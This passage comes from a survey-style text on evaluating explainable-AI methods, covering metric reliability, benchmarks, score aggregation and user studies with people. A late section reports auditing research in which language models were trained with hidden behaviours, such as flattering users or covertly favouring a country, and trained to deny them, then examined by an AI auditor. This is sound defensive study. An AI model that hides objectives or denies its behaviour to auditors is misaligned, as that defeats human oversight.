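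A fairly high feature agreement on COMPAS means little, because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and random lists have an average agreement of 0.71. Rank agreement can understate how similar two lists are. If two lists of 11 words are identical except that the top word in one is at the bottom of the other, every position differs and the score is zero.

Some of the disagreement is also to be expected. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures the effect of a unit change in each input, while the second measures each input's contribution to the output. The same difference gave 2a + b two correct rankings, so the disagreement between the pairs doesn't show that any of the four methods is wrong.

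Agreement between methods also depends on the unit of explanation. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same marked regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions on COMPAS data and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. Their main reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Participants who chose by intuition were judging how plausible an explanation seemed rather than how faithful it was to the model.

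Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed a fidelity metric. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% (12 people) used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, but some of these rules were at least based on a method's theory.

### Testing the metrics

Using a metric to decide helps only if the metric is reliable. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a check from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether different examiners would rank the same candidates alike. Here each image is an examiner and the explanation methods are the candidates. The statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

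α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random.

Tomsett and colleagues tested metrics for scoring explanations on four explanation methods and an edge detector, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and its 10,000 test images. One metric deletes the most relevant pixels first, so the classifier's confidence should fall quickly. Another deletes the least relevant first, so confidence should fall slowly. A third deletes pixels one at a time and correlates each drop in confidence with the pixel's attribution. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each metric ranked the methods across images. The highest alpha was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

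The two deletion orders ranked the methods in opposite ways. When the researchers replaced pixels with the average colour, gradient times input did best with the most relevant pixels first and worst with the least relevant first. When they used random colours instead, SHAP did best with the most relevant pixels first. The edge detector ignores the model, yet it was among the best methods with the least relevant pixels first. It gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over those areas removes little that the classifier needs.

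The edge detector's success is strong evidence against that metric. A low alpha is weaker evidence, because a method may really be more faithful for some images than for others. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one model on one data set, and they present the result as an example of what can go wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) has since used two of their reliability tests to evaluate other metrics.

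Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, start from an example in which one faithfulness metric ranks the gradient first of three methods and another ranks it last. They test a metric by disturbing the input or the model's weights. If the disturbance is too small to change the prediction, the metric's scores should keep a similar distribution and its ranking of the explanation methods should stay the same. If the disturbance changes the prediction, the distribution should differ and the scores should get worse. They score the metric from 0 to 1 on each of these four requirements and average the results.

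Ten popular metrics scored between 0.48 and 0.70 on ImageNet. For comparison, a metric that always returned the same value would score 0.5 by the formula, because it would pass both stability tests and fail both reaction tests. A metric that returned random values would score about 0.46 when ranking three methods.

| Metric | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Faithfulness | 0.70 |
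| Weight randomisation | Dependence on the model | 0.70 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Continuity | 0.62 |
| Max-sensitivity | Continuity | 0.61 |
| Difference between classes | Contrastivity | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.48 |

Faithfulness correlation did barely better than random values. It gave a method the same rank after a small disturbance only about a third of the time, as guessing would with three methods. Pixel flipping, which deletes pixels in order of relevance, did so 71% of the time. But Hedström and colleagues stress that the test measures only reliability. Without correct explanations to compare with, it cannot show that pixel flipping measures faithfulness.

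### Benchmarks and what changes the ranking

Software has made scores easy to produce. A 2023 review cited by Dembinsky and colleagues found 86 metrics in 17 public toolkits. *OpenXAI* (2022), for example, provides six attribution methods and eleven metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness. Researchers have used such tools in larger benchmarks to measure how much the ranking of methods depends on the metric, the model and the data.

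*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) used five faithfulness metrics to test attribution methods on photographs and film reviews. The table gives the results for one image classifier, ResNet-50.

| Metric | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the most relevant pixels go first (high is good) | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.599 |
| Gap between the two deletion orders (high is good) | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 | 0.008 |
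| Similarity to the average heatmap of several models (high is good) | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 | – |
| Infidelity (low is good) | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 | 3.015 |
| Match with patches planted in the images (high is good) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.078 |

Each of the three methods scores best on at least one metric. On the first metric, Grad-CAM does barely better than random scores, because deleting enough pixels in any order lowers the classifier's confidence. The third metric has a different weakness, because an edge detector would produce the same heatmap for every model and so match the average perfectly.

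Across all models and methods, correlations between pairs of metrics ranged from −0.17 to 0.59, with infidelity reversed so that a higher score is always better. The metrics are therefore not interchangeable, though some overlap considerably.

The best method also changed between versions of one network. Averaged over the five metrics, Grad-CAM scored highest for ResNet-50, while integrated gradients scored highest for the deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. LIME did well on text, but Li and colleagues point out that it deletes words and measures the effect on the output, much as two of the metrics do. This similarity may explain part of its score, although LIME also did well on the other metrics.

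Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They tested 7,560 combinations of 17 methods, 20 metrics and models for photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape). For some methods, such as KernelSHAP, metrics for the same property usually agreed on the method's rank. For four others, including DeepLIFT and gradient times input, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. The metrics disagreed most strikingly about a method that combines attention with relevance propagation. On images, three faithfulness metrics ranked it first of 17, two sixteenth and one last.

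Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between data sets and models of the same kind, with exceptions such as the Grad-CAM family. Rankings carried over much less well between kinds of data. LIME's average rank for faithfulness was 14.7 of 17 on images but 5.2 of 14 on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions. A ranking based on images would therefore mislead a developer who works with point clouds.

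Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, as a first choice because it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. "Consistently" seems too strong, since its average rank for faithfulness was 5.7 of 17 on images and 7.0 of 17 on scans, but 8.0 of 14 on point clouds, slightly worse than the middle. It also ranked last on images under all three complexity metrics. Klein and colleagues distrust those metrics because they treat each pixel separately and so give a few scattered pixels a better score than one compact region.

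One way around these conflicts is to test methods on models whose workings are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a set of unit tests, which are small models built for this purpose. A method that fails on such a model has clearly made a mistake, but passing may be weak evidence about how it performs on large networks. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues found that results on simple models with known answers did not indicate what happened with more complex ones. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of benchmarking to the lack of agreed definitions. It proposes formal definitions and applies them to LIME and SHAP.

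### Why adding up scores does not settle the choice

Even with perfectly reliable metrics, it can be unclear which method to choose. For example, method A might score 0.9 for continuity, 0.4 for contrastivity and 0.6 for faithfulness, while method B scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | B, by 0.67 to 0.63 |
| Average with continuity counted twice | A, by 0.70 to 0.63 |
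| At least 0.5 for every property | B, because A fails on contrastivity |
| At least 0.6 for continuity | A |
| Discard any method that another beats on every property | Both remain |

A overtakes B when continuity has more than 1.25 times the weight of each other property. Equal weights are also a choice, and no more neutral than other weights.

Averaging also lets a good score on one property make up for a very bad score on another. A method that gives each class its own fixed random heatmap might score 1 for continuity, 1 for contrastivity and 0 for faithfulness. Its average would be 0.67, the same as B's and higher than A's.

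Klein and colleagues object to averaging raw scores because metrics use different scales and a few extreme values can dominate. They instead rank the methods by median score on each metric, then report each method's average rank and how much its ranks vary. This is an improvement, especially the report of the variation, but the choice of metrics still implicitly weights the average. On the medical scans, three of their eleven faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods identically, so the average counted one ranking three times.

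Average ranks can also depend on methods that nobody would choose. When only A and B are compared, B has the better average rank, 1.33 to A's 1.67. If we add method C, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and method D, with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, A beats both on every property, so its average rank stays at 1.67. But B falls to fourth place for continuity and its average rank becomes 2, which is worse than A's.

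Minimum thresholds stop a method from making up for a disqualifying fault with high scores on other criteria. They make sense when a failure would defeat the purpose of the explanation, as when the heatmap for "cat" is the same as the one for "dog". But a threshold of 0.5 rejects a method that scores 0.49 and accepts one that scores 0.50, and such a figure rarely means anything on its own. It seems better to base the minimum on how random attributions and an edge detector score on the same metric.

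A method is dominated if another method beats it on every property. Discarding only dominated methods requires no weights. Here it removes C and D, but it can't separate A from B. It also becomes less useful as the number of metrics grows. If scores on three properties were unrelated, one of two methods would dominate the other about a quarter of the time. With 20 unrelated metrics, this would happen about once in 500,000 comparisons. Real metrics are partly correlated, so the true chance is higher, but most methods will still tend to remain when there are many metrics.

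A sensible procedure would first set a minimum for faithfulness and then discard dominated methods. The developer should base any weights on her intended use and check whether changing them modestly would reverse the result.

### No best method in every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a deeper reason why no ranking holds everywhere. They treat many attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, as ways of approximating the model f near an input x₀ with a simple model g. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, the altered inputs on which g should match f, and in how they measure the error ℓ between the two models.

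Let G be the set of simple models on offer, such as all linear functions. The distance between f and G is the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve over all inputs:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood of x₀, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G). They find the input where the explanation's error is largest and take the straight line from x₀ to that input as the second neighbourhood. The explanation is a member of G, so its largest error can't be smaller than d(f, G).

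The flat-topped network, whose output stops rising at x = 1, illustrates this if inputs run from 0 to 2. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the local approximation is a flat line at 1, which is exact down to x = 1 but wrong by 1 at x = 0. Integrated gradients give x a credit of 1 over the distance of 2 from the baseline at 0. This corresponds to the line x/2, which is exact at 0 and 2 but wrong by 0.5 at x = 1. The straight line with the smallest worst-case error is x/2 + 0.25, which is never wrong by more than 0.25. The gradient suits someone interested in small changes near x = 2, while integrated gradients suit someone comparing the input with the baseline.

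The theorem sets no useful limit when the model is simple enough to belong to G, as with 2a + b, where d(f, G) is zero. It also does not mean that all methods are equally good in the neighbourhood a user cares about, so it makes sense to choose that neighbourhood before choosing a method. Many faithfulness metrics also define a neighbourhood by the changes they make to the input, and a method will tend to score well when the metric's changes resemble its own.

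*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user learns about a model from an explanation of one output. If the user assumes little or nothing about the model, common explanations rule out too few possible behaviours to be informative. They become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust. In the flat-topped network, a gradient of zero at x = 2 is compatible with any behaviour further away, unless the user knows how quickly the slope can change. On this view, a developer who wants informative explanations may need to restrict the model before comparing explanation methods.

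### Training for a better score

If a metric measures what a user needs, a developer can design a method to optimise it directly. Yeh and colleagues did something close to this when they derived the attributions that minimise infidelity for a given set of changes. Someone who wants to predict the effect of those changes should use those attributions. Optimising also forces the developer to state the goal as a formula, which others can criticise.

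A method's score can improve without its explanations getting better. For example, a method trained only for continuity could learn to return the same explanation for every input. The experiments that inflated the comprehensiveness of random words changed the model rather than the explainer, but they show how much a score can rise without any gain in faithfulness.

A score is also poor evidence that a method is good if the developer has used it in training or to choose settings, such as the number of samples. Klein and colleagues chose their methods' settings by looking at heatmaps, to avoid biasing the scores, but this can favour heatmaps that merely look plausible. It would be fairer to tune on one metric and report others that work on different principles, along with the scores of useless controls.

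*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model instead of the explanation method. It adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so the developer can control how much they disagree. People will use the retrained model, and explanations of it need not be false just because training made them agree. However, two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement can't replace a test of faithfulness.

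### How researchers and practitioners choose

Few people seem to choose methods by comparing scores. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 24 worked in academia and 6 in industry. Feature attribution was the most common type of method, and its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

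| Question | Answer | People (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| | Popular | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 |
| | Easy for the end user | 8 |
| How did you check that explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| | Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| | Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
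| | Ran a user study | 4 |
| | Did not check, but they matched expectations | 5 |
| | Did not check and was unsure | 3 |
| What was difficult? | Knowing how to check quality | 15 |
| | Choosing the method's parameters | 9 |
| | Choosing a method | 8 |

The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, mainly tests whether an explanation is plausible. The five people who accepted explanations because they matched expectations relied on the same kind of evidence but made no formal comparison.

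Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that metrics matter in real work. The survey doesn't establish this, since it didn't ask why people avoided metrics, and about a third of the respondents had used one. Experiments with people are needed to test whether better scores lead to better human performance.

Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied. Fifteen said the explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and eleven said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. They also warn that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

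## Tests with people, on simplified and on real tasks

Experiments with people use either a simplified task (a human-grounded test) or the real task with its intended users (an application-grounded test). Both kinds are rare, and their results depend heavily on the task.

### How few papers report such tests

Three groups of researchers have counted these tests. Nauta and colleagues looked at papers that introduce an explanation method. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database for papers on explainable AI published over a decade. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who also ran the survey of practitioners, covered papers from three leading machine-learning conferences.

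| Count | Papers covered | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, from 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI | 0.7% (128 papers) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2024 | 11% |

The 0.7% is a minimum. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Their list did not include "user study", so they missed papers that used only that term. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but judging by the other two counts, the error could be larger than that, at least for the leading conferences.

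The 11% is uncertain too, because a language model labelled the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. An error rate of around 12% matters when the share being measured is only 11%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The difference between 22% and 11% is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and Nauta and colleagues found that the share stayed at around 20% throughout the period they studied.

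Tests with experts are rarer still. Only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, or about 5% of the 312 papers, involved domain experts. The tests also vary in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many did little more than ask participants whether a method was explainable, or compare it with an obviously worse one.

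### What participants do

Many experiments use forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output. Others ask participants to spot the model's errors. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which participants saw four predictions with their explanations and had to pick the correct one. Predicting outputs and spotting errors require different knowledge. Someone who understands exactly how a biased classifier works can predict its outputs, but can't spot its errors without knowing the right answers.

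The easiest option is to ask people to rate explanations for qualities such as clarity or plausibility, but there is little agreement on how to do this. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found a lack of validated and standardised measures. Two studies' results for "trust", for example, may not be comparable if their participants answered different questions about it.

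### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to test whether heatmaps help people learn how an image classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a heatmap could not reveal the answer. This avoids the problem with Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation trick.

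The researchers used three tasks:

- Telling huskies from wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background.
- Telling apart the leaves of two plant families whose shapes don't distinguish them.
- Telling kit foxes from red foxes in ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier got wrong.

After the researchers removed inattentive participants, each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps from different explanation methods, and one saw no heatmaps. The last group saw heatmaps computed from the image alone, to test whether any heatmap helps by making people pay more attention.

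The usefulness score is the accuracy of the group with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of the group without them, averaged over the three rounds. For huskies and wolves, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without heatmaps, which gives a score of 1.34. In the table, an asterisk marks results significantly better than no heatmap. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output.

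| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Computed from the image alone | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The best method depended on the task. The gradient tied for last of the six for huskies and wolves but tied for first for leaves, and no method helped with foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks. Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance, because each group gave only about 210 answers per round, which gives its accuracy a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

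Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured with a pixel-deletion test. The relation was weak and perhaps negative. Some of the methods that were least useful on the husky and leaf tasks had the best faithfulness scores. Colin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness metrics predict usefulness poorly and may no longer be a good guide for developing new methods.

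This comparison is good evidence against using the deletion score alone to predict usefulness, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. It covers only six methods and three tasks, and in one task nothing helped. Deletion also creates unnatural images, so the score may not measure faithfulness well.

Another measure, how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, tracked usefulness more closely. Heatmaps helped less when the regions looked alike. A heatmap shows which regions the classifier used, but not which features of those regions mattered. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. This could plausibly explain why heatmaps failed with foxes, but the explanation needs testing on more than three tasks.

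### Comparing metrics with people's ratings

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven metrics with the opinions of 167 people recruited online. The participants rated 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each explanation was a table showing the original case beside the changed one, with the changes highlighted. The metrics were:

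- Sparsity: the number of features changed.
- Proximity: the total size of the changes.
- Closeness: the average distance from the changed case to its five nearest training cases.
- Diversity: how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- Oracle score: the probability that the model gives to the new class, multiplied by the probability from a second, independently trained model.
- Trust score: the distance to training cases in the nearest other class, divided by the distance to those in the predicted class.
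- Completeness: the share of the SHAP importance of the top five features that belongs to the changed ones.

Participants answered five questions about each explanation, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The answers to the five questions were closely related, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one overall rating.

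Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating. The correlation was 0.307, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.49, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

Within some data sets, the correlations were larger than these overall ones. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, several correlated positively, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. A metric that appeared to work for one data set could therefore be useless or misleading for another.

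It is unclear whether people preferred fewer or more changes. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as showing that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But 1 was the best rating on their scale and 4 the worst, and they don't say that they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people preferred more changes, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings. The strength of the correlations is the same either way.

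Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with several kinds of predictive model. The best kind of model still did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating. They looked most closely at satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where the best combination accounted for 33% of the variation. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the combination after trying all the others.

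The study could easily have missed small effects. With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting one of 0.3. Participants also disagreed considerably with one another, which weakens any correlation between their ratings and a metric. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical value. That is reasonable if the metric is supposed to replace people's ratings, although a weaker correlation could still interest a researcher.

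People also give higher ratings to plausible explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. All 85 counterfactuals changed the model's output, but participants could not check this, so a false explanation that matched their beliefs about mushrooms might have received excellent ratings.

### When a simplified task gives the wrong answer

A simplified task can also mislead researchers about which explanations people will prefer on the real one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two versions of an experiment in which a simulated AI judged whether the fat in a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. The AI was right on 75% of the plates.

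In the simplified version, 183 people saw the correct fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the real version, 102 other people judged the plates themselves. Some had no help, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation and explanations. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both types.

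| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: participants who trusted this type more | 58% | 42% |
| Simplified task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: participants who trusted this type more | 35% | 65% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the simplified task, participants preferred the similar plates and trusted them more than the list of ingredients. In the real task, both results reversed, but participants were better at resisting the AI's mistakes when they saw the similar plates. A developer who chose by the trust ratings from the real task would have picked the list of ingredients, which left people more exposed to those mistakes.

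Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, so participants in the simplified task preferred the type that needed less thought. In the real task, they could ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, the type preferred in the simplified task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

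The evidence is stronger for trust and preference than for performance. The two types of explanation led to equally good predictions on the simplified task, and overall accuracy on the real task did not differ significantly. The only performance difference that the simplified task failed to predict appeared when the AI was wrong. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but judging photographs online has much lower stakes than making a medical or financial decision.

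Explanations improved accuracy on the real task from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. However, people would have done just as well by accepting every recommendation, since the AI was right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. The misleading explanations would have scored better on a test that counted trust as success.

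### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments used professional analysts, real transactions and a fraud model already in use at an online retailer. The model approves transactions that look safe and rejects those that look very risky. Analysts review the uncertain ones.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three analysts 1,300 of these transactions, half of them fraudulent. They first worked with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score as well, and finally with explanations too. The explanations listed the six most important features according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a program that credits features along the path through each decision tree.

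The analysts were most accurate with the data alone, at 62.0%. Their accuracy fell to 51.0% when they also saw the score, and was between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The improvement from explanations over the score alone was not statistically significant. For SHAP it was 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 18, so the true benefit could have been large or negligible. Both the score and the explanations made the analysts faster than with the data alone.

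Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. The same three analysts reviewed transactions they had not seen before. The researchers kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Analysts could now pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two new conditions served as controls, one with explanations that listed random features and one with explanations that listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

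The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost, because at a 15% fraud rate an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the transaction's value. A wrongly blocked sale cost 0.8 times its value, to allow for the chance of losing the sale or the customer. Each legitimate sale was worth four times its value, including future purchases. The share of money lost is then

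(3 × missed fraud + 0.8 × blocked legitimate sales) / (4 × all legitimate sales)

where each term is a value in dollars. Suppose that ten transactions are worth $100 each and two are fraudulent. The eight legitimate ones could bring in $3,200. An analyst who misses one fraud and blocks one legitimate sale loses $380, or about 12%.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy at 50% fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Money lost at 15% fraud | Seconds per decision at 15% fraud |
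|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

At the real fraud rate, none of the explanation methods significantly reduced the money lost compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower. Random and irrelevant features led to similar losses, so there was no sign that the content of the real explanations helped.

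The explanations did make the analysts more confident. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. A survey of their opinions would have favoured LIME, although the losses with LIME were the highest in the table. The analysts also recognised that the random and irrelevant explanations were poor, but this didn't measurably change their results.

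Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast their findings sharply with the earlier experiment, where they say explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so the two experiments had similar results on that comparison. Their results differ more clearly on the score itself, which reduced accuracy in the first experiment and increased it in the second. The artificial fraud rate may explain this difference, because analysts used to seeing much less fraud may have approved too many transactions.

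Neither experiment shows that explanations are useless for fraud detection. The company had only three analysts, and they used the explanations differently. One stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another checked them carefully against the data. Testing more transactions would make the results for these three more precise but would reveal little about other analysts.

In both experiments the analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, and then the explanations, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. They also received little feedback, and might have learned to use the explanations better given several months. The results cover only lists of important features, and only cases where the model was unsure.

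### Explanations in joint decisions

The literature review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports mixed results from experiments on other joint decisions by people and AI. In some studies, explanations improved joint performance or reduced over-reliance on the AI, while others found no effect. This list of results does not provide an estimate of the average effect.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that most earlier studies that found a benefit from explanations used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a person alone 60%. Any explanation that persuades her to accept every recommendation, even a false one, will raise her accuracy to 90%. If both are right 75% of the time, accepting everything gains her nothing, and she can improve only by recognising when the AI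 is wrong.

The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The two together did better than either alone on every task, a result called complementary performance. But explanations helped no more than showing how confident the AI was. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise argues that explanations rarely enable complementary performance.

The user's skill also affects whether explanations help. In an experiment on human-machine teams, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) found that experts did significantly worse with explanations. The researchers attribute this to the effort of paying attention to the explanations. Explanations that help beginners may therefore not help experts, even on the same task.

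### Finding planted flaws in language models

Some recent tests measure whether interpretability tools help an auditor find a flaw that researchers deliberately trained into a language model. Since the researchers know what they planted, they can check the auditor's answer. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one such test. In the largest recent versions, the auditor is another AI system, so the tests are easy to repeat but don't directly measure what people can do.

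In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses per investigation. It succeeded if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second language model to write many texts for the target to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals helped with some of the easier targets, but sparse autoencoders added little for any type of target model.

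A tool can score low even when it produces useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed relevant evidence when tested separately but didn't improve the auditor's results. The auditor sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or did not form the right hypothesis from it. A more capable auditor, or a person, might do better with the same tool.

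Flaws planted by narrow training may also be easier to find than behaviours that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on natural behaviours. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

In the test, another AI system read the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It did this with and without tools that read the model's internal activations. The researchers had already run the edits, so they could check the predictions without having to decide which explanation was true.

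None of the three tools improved the predictions. One was a sparse autoencoder, one described activations in words, and one answered questions about them. This held for both target models in the main test and with three AI systems making the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. For the tool that described activations, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

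They say all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws, although Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from sparse autoencoders even with planted flaws. Success with a planted flaw is therefore weak evidence that a tool will help with natural behaviour. Failure here is also weak evidence that a tool will fail with planted flaws, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden objective. The predictor already had the full conversation, which left the tools less to add, and it could not use them to intervene on the model. A tool that added nothing here might still help an auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to look for.

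## Whether task tests can replace property tests

Property scores have been poor predictors of how well people do with explanations. One response is to stop calculating them and to test only whether explanations help with a task. The argument for this has three premises:

- Explanations exist to serve a task.
- Good property scores do not guarantee success at the task.
- Researchers can measure success at the task directly.

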